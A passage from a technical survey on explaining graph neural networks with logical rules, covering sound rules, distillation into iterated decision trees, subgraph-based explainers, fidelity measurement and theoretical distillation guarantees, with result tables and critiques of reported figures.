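| WordNet, also with rules that use negation | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 |

Forbidding negative weights reduced accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on LUBM and by 14.6 on the dataset that includes rules with negation. It increased accuracy on all the other datasets, by as much as 18.2 points on NELLv1. Part of these increases may come from the choice of threshold. Morris and colleagues had noted in their study of sum networks that these benchmarks offer few usable examples for setting the threshold.

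On the third dataset, the networks classified everything correctly but had almost no sound rules. In the 2024 study, sum networks without negative weights were equally accurate on this type of data, and all the rules used to create the dataset were sound for them. Morris and Horrocks explain that the pair (x, y) is one node and the reversed pair (y, x) is its neighbour. A rule R(x, y) → R(y, x) therefore refers to the colour of a neighbour, which simple rules cannot do.

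The mean networks may still have learned the rules, however. In the encoding, every pair has exactly one reversed pair, so the average over reversed pairs is the value at that one node. A mean network can copy this value and so follow R(x, y) → R(y, x) on every knowledge graph. The proof that such a rule is unsound needs a node with many reversed pairs, which the encoding never produces, so a rule can fail the test even though it holds on every knowledge graph.

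### Rules that are sound but absurd

Some of the sound rules had empty bodies, which means the network makes the prediction for every node. The LUBM networks had two such rules on average, and the FB237v1 networks had 29. One LUBM rule classifies everything as a publication, and one FB237v1 rule classifies any two things that occur together in a fact as siblings.

The rule about publications follows from the direction of the edges and the lack of negative weights. In these experiments, information travels along the direction of the edges, and publications in LUBM have no incoming edges, so the network treats a publication as a colourless node without neighbours. To recognise publications, the network has to return true at such a node. Since this node has the lowest possible values and no weight is negative, the network must then return true at every other node. With negative weights, it could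 have returned false at students and departments.

The test scores fit this explanation. Without negative weights, the share of LUBM predictions that were correct fell from 96.9% to 87.8%, while the share of true facts that the networks found hardly changed. But no one could tell from an accuracy of 91.5% that the network classifies every professor as a publication. Under another sound rule, everyone who advises someone is an associate professor. Because a sound rule is guaranteed to hold of the network, even when it is false of universities, it is useful for finding errors like these.

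### Predictions that no short rule covers

A network can make many predictions even when no rule of the kinds discussed so far is sound for it. For example, the network for "at least half of the neighbours are blue" returns false at a node whose only neighbour is colourless, whatever the node's own colours are, so no simple rule is sound for it.

For such cases, Morris and Horrocks construct a separate rule for each prediction. Its body describes the node's surroundings, up to as many steps away as the network has layers. It lists colours that each node must have and fixes the exact number of neighbours in each relation that occurs there. Extra neighbours could lower an average, but the rule does not apply when there are any. If the network returns true at a node with two blue and two colourless neighbours, the rule is "if x has exactly four neighbours and at least two of them are blue, then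 return true", and a node with six neighbours needs a different rule.

On LUBM, these rules had 25 conditions on average. Morris and Horrocks reduced the average to 11 by first checking whether a simple sound rule gives the same prediction. On average across five networks, simple rules covered all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions, and most of the failures (72) came from one network. This coverage overstates how much the simple rules explain, since "everything is a publication" covers every correctly labelled publication without explaining how the network recognises one.

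The remaining rules can be very long. The rule for one correctly identified department has 1,914 conditions. Morris and Horrocks suggest shortening such rules by deleting facts from the node's surroundings as long as the prediction stays the same. One can also allow additional neighbours, up to the number at which the prediction would change.

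## Distilling a readable formula from a trained network

An exact translation of a network is usually too long to read, and sound rules may cover few of its predictions. *Distillation* fits a short formula to the network's behaviour on a dataset, without guaranteeing that the formula is exact or sound. Fidelity measures the share of inputs on which the formula and the network agree. In *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024) developed a method that can in principle output any FOC2 formula.

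Most work on distillation concerns networks that classify whole graphs. Such a network merges the final vectors of all nodes into one vector and computes a single label from it, so the matching formula has no free variable.

### Formulas as matrix products

The adjacency matrix A of a graph has a row and a column for each node, with a 1 wherever an edge joins the two nodes. A colour is a column with a 1 for each node that has the colour and a 0 for every other node. Multiplying A by this column gives the number of neighbours of that colour that each node has.

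The example of Pluska and colleagues uses the same graph as the first section, apart from the names of the nodes. In the order a, b, c, d, with a and d red, we have

```
       0 1 1 0               1
A  =   1 0 1 0      Red  =   0
       1 1 0 1               0
       0 0 1 0               1
```

The formula is "x has more than one neighbour that does not have exactly one red neighbour", or ◇≥2 ¬◇=1 Red. One evaluates it from the inside out:

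| Step | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Multiply by A: number of red neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Exactly one red neighbour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not exactly one red neighbour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply by A: number of such neighbours | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| More than one such neighbour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula is true at b and c. To count in a different set of nodes, one replaces A with another matrix, such as the all-ones matrix for all nodes or the all-ones matrix minus A for non-neighbours. Each of the eight sets in EMLC, the modal form of FOC2, has a matrix, so this method can evaluate every FOC2 classifier.

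### Iterated decision trees

A decision tree sorts its inputs by a series of yes-no questions. Each leaf stands for the conjunction of the answers that lead to it, and a set of leaves for the disjunction of these conjunctions. In an *iterated decision tree*, every question compares a count with a number, and later trees can count the nodes that earlier trees sorted into certain leaves.

For the example formula, the tree in the first layer sorts nodes by their number of red neighbours:

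```
        at least one red neighbour?
           no /          \ yes
          none        more than one?
                      no /      \ yes
                     one       several
```

The leaves "none" and "several" together express "not exactly one red neighbour". A tree in the second layer then only has to test whether x has more than one neighbour in these two leaves. Pluska and colleagues prove that iterated trees with k layers express exactly the EMLC formulas with at most k nested quantifiers.

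### Fitting the trees layer by layer

The algorithm runs the trained network on a set of graphs and records each node's vector after every layer. It then fits one layer of trees to each layer of the network:

1. *Build a table.* Each node of each graph gets a row. The columns contain its counts for every available set of nodes and every available predicate, which at the start are the colours. The target is the network's vector at that node after the current layer.
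2. *Grow a tree.* A standard algorithm chooses the question that makes the target vectors within each of the two resulting groups as similar as possible. It then repeats this within each group.
3. *Choose leaf sets.* The algorithm groups leaves whose target vectors are similar.
4. *Add predicates.* Each leaf set becomes a new column of zeros and ones, which the next layer can use like a colour.

Suppose the network's vectors at a, b, c and d are the single numbers 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Asking whether a node is red puts 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.9 with 0.8. If c and d also had another colour, asking about that colour would put 0.8 with 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.9. The algorithm would prefer the question about red because it puts closer numbers together.

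A tree with ten leaves has 1,024 leaf sets, so the algorithm selects only some of them. It starts with the single leaves and repeatedly merges the two sets with the closest target values, which produces 2k − 1 sets for k leaves. If the average targets in the tree above were 0.1 for "none", 0.8 for "one" and 0.2 for "several", it would first merge "none" with "several", which gives the predicate that the example formula needs. The last merge produces the set of all leaves, whose predicate is true at every node, so counting the neighbours that satisfy it gives a node's degree.

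The final tree is trained on one row per graph, with the network's label for that graph as the target. It splits on how many nodes in the whole graph satisfy a predicate. Pruning removes branches that reduce the error too little to justify their extra leaves. The program then discards all earlier trees and leaf sets that the final tree does not use, which changes none of the predictions.

Pluska and colleagues tested a more limited version than the one in their theorem. Before the final layer, its trees count only the node itself and its neighbours, and they have a depth of at most two. Each layer has several trees, each fitted to a different random selection of the columns. The resulting formulas combine statements of the form "at least N nodes satisfy φ", where φ is a graded modal formula. They cannot express nested statements about non-neighbours. This restriction suits networks that have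 local layers and merge all nodes only at the end, and it made no notable difference to performance.

Many networks average over neighbours, so the tested trees can also use conditions on proportions, such as whether more than half of x's neighbours are red. This needs only one more division per count. Like ratio modal logic, the extended language cannot express "more red than blue neighbours".

### Where the tree beats the network

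Pluska and colleagues distilled GIN networks, which sum over neighbours, and GCN networks, which scale the sum down according to the nodes' degrees. They used three real datasets and one synthetic one. AIDS contains 2,000 molecules labelled by their activity against HIV, BZR contains 405 molecules labelled by how strongly they bind to a receptor, and PROTEINS contains 1,113 proteins, some of which are enzymes. The synthetic dataset, BAMultiShapes, contains random graphs with houses, wheels and grids attached. Each graph is labelled by whether it has exactly two of these three shapes.

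Three more datasets contain 1,000 random graphs each, all with 13 nodes, labelled by a formula:

- ψ0: more than half of all nodes are marked.
- ψ1: some node has fewer than 4 or more than 9 neighbours.
- ψ2: at more than half of all nodes, more than half of the neighbours have more than 6 neighbours themselves.

Only ψ1 can be written in FOC2 for graphs of every size, because the other two formulas use proportions. On graphs with 13 nodes, those two can also be written in FOC2, by replacing "more than half of all nodes" with "at least seven nodes" and treating each possible number of neighbours as a separate case.

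The table gives the results for GCN in per cent, averaged over ten splits of the data. The last three columns show how often GCN agreed with the distilled tree, with a tree trained only on the true labels, and with the separately trained GIN:

| Dataset | Accuracy of GCN | Accuracy of distilled tree | Agreement: distilled tree | Agreement: tree from labels | Agreement: GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
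| AIDS | 92 | 99 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| BZR | 81 | 79 | 80 | 79 | 90 |
| PROTEINS | 72 | 73 | 84 | 80 | 90 |
| ψ0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ψ1 | 88 | 93 | 92 | 85 | 94 |
| ψ2 | 81 | 94 | 83 | 81 | 86 |
| BAMultiShapes | 99 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 97 |

Pluska and colleagues conclude that the tree outperforms the network when the true labels come from a formula. This is right for accuracy on ψ1 and ψ2, but a formula that is more accurate than a network cannot match it. If two classifiers have accuracies p and q on yes-no labels, their agreement f satisfies

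p + q − 1 ≤ f ≤ 1 − |p − q|

On ψ2, the accuracies of the network and the tree differ by 13 percentage points, so fidelity cannot exceed 87%. It is 83%, which means the two give different answers on 17 out of 100 graphs. The network misclassifies 19 graphs and the tree 6, so only the tree is right on 15, only the network is right on 2, and both are wrong on 4. The tree therefore reproduces only about 4 of the network's 19 errors, and someone who used the formula to predict where the network fails would miss most of its failures.

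A classifier that is always right agrees with the network exactly where the network is right, so its fidelity equals the network's accuracy. The distilled tree's fidelity is only 2 points higher than that accuracy on ψ2, and no higher on AIDS.

Trees trained only on the true labels reached 96% on ψ1 and 99% on ψ2, more than the trees distilled from GCN, so the distilled tree's higher accuracy does not seem to come from the network. More likely, a short formula fits the correct labels more easily than it fits the network's errors.

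Some of the distilled trees were equivalent to the formulas ψ0 and ψ1. The trees cannot have been equivalent to ψ1 on every split, since the average accuracy was only 93%. For ψ2, the trees gave a more complex formula that approximates it. Every graph had 13 nodes, so the experiment did not test whether the distilled formulas or the networks generalise to larger graphs.

Using the hidden vectors raised the trees' agreement with the network by 7 points on ψ1, 4 on PROTEINS and at most 2 elsewhere. But on BZR and PROTEINS, GCN agreed with GIN, a different network, on 90% of the graphs, and with the tree distilled from GCN itself on only 80% and 84% respectively. Accuracy on BZR dropped only slightly, but the average of the F1 scores for the two classes fell from 73 to 65, which suggests that the tree handles the rarer class worse.

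### Rules that describe the dataset

On the AIDS dataset, the distilled tree can be reduced to checking whether the molecule has more than 12 nodes. This rule is over 99% accurate, compared with 92% for the network. Pluska and colleagues know of no earlier network or explanation method that found it.

But GCN cannot be computing this rule. In the form that Pluska and colleagues describe, it averages the final vectors of all nodes, so it gives any graph the same label as a graph made of two separate copies of it. Activity against HIV is also unlikely to depend only on a molecule's size. The rule probably reflects how the dataset was put together, which matters when using the dataset to compare networks.

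One rule distilled for BAMultiShapes classifies a graph as having exactly two of the shapes if more than 31.2% of its nodes have between 3 and 11 neighbours and at least 15 nodes have at most one neighbour. The rule was right on every test graph, although it doesn't check for a house, a wheel or a grid. The network may well rely on similar statistics, because local message passing cannot recognise such shapes in general. But the tree's 99% fidelity to the network is not evidence of this. The network is 99% accurate and the tree 100%, so they must agree on at least 99% of the graphs, whatever properties they use.

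The distilled models for BZR and PROTEINS were much larger, often containing more than ten decision trees. Pluska and colleagues left interpreting them to future work.

### Formulas about subgraphs

Other methods build a formula from statements that a graph contains a certain pattern. GLGExplainer (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts*, 2022) first uses a separate program to find the edges that most influence each prediction. These edges form small subgraphs, which GLGExplainer sorts into a few clusters. It then fits a Boolean formula, such as "the graph has a subgraph from cluster 0 and none from cluster 1", to the network's labels. Azzolin and colleagues report a fidelity of 98% on BAMultiShapes and 83% on Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations.

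A reader cannot check such a formula by looking at a graph, since finding the influential edges and their clusters takes two further trained networks. In *GraphTrail*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues replaced each cluster with a typical subgraph that a reader can recognise, and fidelity on BAMultiShapes fell from 48% to 0%. The 48% was already far below the original 98%, but they used a different network, and GLGExplainer still reached 93% on another architecture. For Mutagenicity, they found that test data had leaked into the original experiment.

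GraphTrail uses the fact that a local network's vector at a node depends only on the node's unravelling. It lists all the different unravellings in a dataset and calculates a Shapley value for each, which is the average change in the quality of the network's predictions from adding the nodes with that unravelling to a selection of other nodes. It then searches for a short Boolean formula about which of the most important unravellings occur in a graph. The formula ignores how often they occur, so it cannot directly express "more than 12 nodes". GraphTrail displays each unravelling as a subgraph that produces it, although different subgraphs, such as a triangle and a six-cycle, can produce the same unravelling.

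Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *LogicXGNN* that these methods measure fidelity before this last step and not on the subgraphs that users see. They propose *data-grounded fidelity*, which applies the final rules to the graphs themselves. A graph counts as a failure if it satisfies no class's rule or the rules of several classes, so a score can be lower than guessing would give.

LogicXGNN starts from the network's final vectors. One decision tree finds the coordinates and thresholds that best separate the predicted classes. Each node is then described by the shape of its surroundings and by which of these coordinates exceed their thresholds. A second tree builds rules for the network's labels from statements about which kinds of node occur, and further trees express the thresholds in terms of the colours in the surroundings. In a small example with five graphs, the result is "some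 node has exactly two neighbours".

The same method can get very different scores depending on who measures fidelity and how (all figures in per cent):

| Dataset and method | Azzolin and colleagues | Armgaan and colleagues | Geng and colleagues, data-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes, GLGExplainer | 98 | 48 | 31 |
| BAMultiShapes, GraphTrail | – | 87 | 80 |
| BAMultiShapes, LogicXGNN | – | – | 83 |
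| Mutagenicity, GLGExplainer | 83 | 62 | 39 |
| Mutagenicity, GraphTrail | – | 72 | 66 |
| Mutagenicity, LogicXGNN | – | – | 81 |

The teams trained their own networks, so not all of the differences come from the measure. But a result on BBBP, another dataset of molecules, shows why the final step matters. None of the subgraphs in GraphTrail's rules for BBBP was a valid chemical fragment, so its rule never applied and every molecule got the same label. This gave a data-grounded fidelity of 50%, because the measure weights the two classes equally. LogicXGNN reached 85%. On larger datasets, LogicXGNN's scores ranged from 87% for Reddit down to 60% for Twitch, which is not far above the 50% that a constant answer gets with two classes.

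LogicXGNN collects its examples from training graphs that the network classifies correctly, so its rules are unlikely to reproduce the network's errors, as with the distilled trees on ψ2.

### Searching for formulas from outside

One can also treat the network as a black box and search directly for a formula. *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) does this for node classifiers. Its formulas use only colours, ∧ and ◇, without negation or counting. The search keeps the 10,000 best formulas, extends each at a random place, and repeats this ten times.

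They compared two ways to score a formula. One generates 100 random graphs that satisfy it and averages the network's output on them. The other measures fidelity on a validation set. The task was to find the nodes of type B that belong to a house-shaped part of a large graph, which is true of half of them. The formulas with the highest network output had a fidelity of only 50% to 51%, while the search for fidelity found formulas with 97%. One of the latter was

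B ∧ ◇A ∧ ◇( C ∧ ◇C ∧ ◇( B ∧ ◇B ) )

This formula describes part of a house with A at the top, two B nodes below it and two C nodes at the bottom. The formulas with the highest output instead required neighbours of type D, which never occur in a house. So an input that produces an extreme output can be very different from the inputs the network usually classifies as true.

### Starting from minimal explanations

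In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) first explain each prediction separately. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other facts are. Their method works for SGC, a network without activation functions between its layers, because SGC's score for each class is a weighted sum of the input features.

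Suppose the nodes are documents and the features are words. Four words nearby contribute +4, +2, +1 and −3 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, so the lead is 4. If we fix only the word worth +4, the worst case is that the words worth +2 and +1 disappear and the one worth −3 stays. The lead is still 1, so the first word alone is an explanation. To find such a set, the method starts with all the words fixed and removes each one from the set in turn if the prediction is still guaranteed without fixing it.

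A decision tree then predicts the network's answer from statements such as "the explanation contains this word at distance 2". Cavalcante and Rocha compared it with a version of LogicXGNN for node classification, using the same maximum tree depth:

| Dataset | Fidelity | Rules | Fidelity of LogicXGNN | Rules of LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
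| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

The guarantee holds for each node's explanation but not for the rules that combine them. The fidelity figures also do not show how well a reader could predict the network's answers from the graph and the rules alone, because applying a rule to a node requires first running the network there and computing the explanation of its answer. That explanation already contains information about the answer, since a word can appear in it only if it favours the predicted class over some other class. The explanations are minimal but can still be long, with an average of 629 facts on PubMed.

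### Networks designed to be readable

Distillation is easier if the network already has a suitable form. *DT+GNN* (2022) presents a network with a structure that lets decision trees replace its parts after training. In LogiX-GIN, which Ragno, in *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, describes, the weights are non-negative and the inputs are 0 or 1, so one can read a rule directly from each layer. For example, a layer that returns true when

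5x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2.5 > 0

computes x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃). Such layers are hard to train in deep networks, so Ragno and colleagues first train an ordinary GIN and then fit the readable layers to it one by one. The result gives graded modal rules. But a last round of training uses the true labels, so these rules describe the new network and not necessarily the original one.

In *Beyond Message Passing*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) learn rules directly from the data, without a neural network. Trees trained only on labels also give good results, which suggests that a network may not be necessary if the aim is an accurate and readable classifier. To understand an existing network, one still has to compare the rules with its predictions.

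### When distillation can be guaranteed

None of these methods guarantees in advance that it will find a formula with high fidelity. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adsera, 2024) gives a condition under which such a guarantee is possible for ordinary decision trees. The condition is that the network computes the same function as some unknown tree of depth r with d yes-no inputs, and that its hidden values represent every path that starts at the root of this tree. A path is represented if some weighted sum of the hidden values, with weights of limited size, is 1 when an input follows the path and 0 otherwise.

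An algorithm can then find a suitable tree in time polynomial in d and 2^r. It extends candidate paths one question at a time, drops those that the hidden values do not represent, and assembles a tree from the rest. Without access to hidden values, no known method is substantially faster than d^r. For d = 1,000 and r = 10, 2^r is about a thousand, while d^r is 10³⁰.

Le and Weber (2026) extend this result to graphs in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*. They distil a large network of any kind into a graph neural network in which each node stores one bit and updates it for l rounds, using a decision tree as the update rule. An ordinary decision tree would not be a suitable target because, for instance, no such tree of polynomial size can determine whether a path of at most two edges joins two given nodes, whereas a simple update rule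 can.

For each path in the update tree, the large network's hidden values must now represent the result of running all l rounds with that path in place of the whole tree. If they do, then for any ε > 0 the algorithm finds, with high probability, a graph neural network whose fidelity on inputs from the given distribution is at least 1 − ε.

The algorithm needs a polynomial number of examples, but its running time is polynomial in sⁿ and 2^(nrl), where n is the number of nodes, s is the size of the update tree, and nrl is the number of nodes times the number of rounds times the tree's depth. Le and Weber therefore call the algorithm efficient only for a fixed number of nodes, a constant number of rounds and shallow trees. Even for six nodes, six rounds and depth 2, 2^(nrl) is 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹. The theorem also allows a separate update tree for each numbered node. The theorem does not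 cover Pluska and colleagues' algorithm, which produces formulas that count nodes and apply to graphs of any size.

In experiments with six nodes and six rounds, Le and Weber used a faster, simplified version of the algorithm. At depths 2 and 3, the large network was always right, but the distilled networks were right on only about 75% and 90% of inputs. At depth 2, accuracy stayed at 76% even when the search tested every candidate path.

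They also checked whether the hidden values represented the paths of the true update trees, by fitting weighted sums to minimise the squared error. Always answering 1/2 would give an error of 0.25. Without a limit on the weights, the average test error was 0.21 at depth 2, 0.33 at depth 3, 0.10 at depth 4 and 0.06 at depth 5. However, the large network itself was right on only 88% of inputs at depth 4 and 78% at depth 5. With the weight limit they tested, the errors were between 0.22 and 1.94. Training a network to perfect accuracy therefore did not ensure that its hidden values met the theorem's condition.
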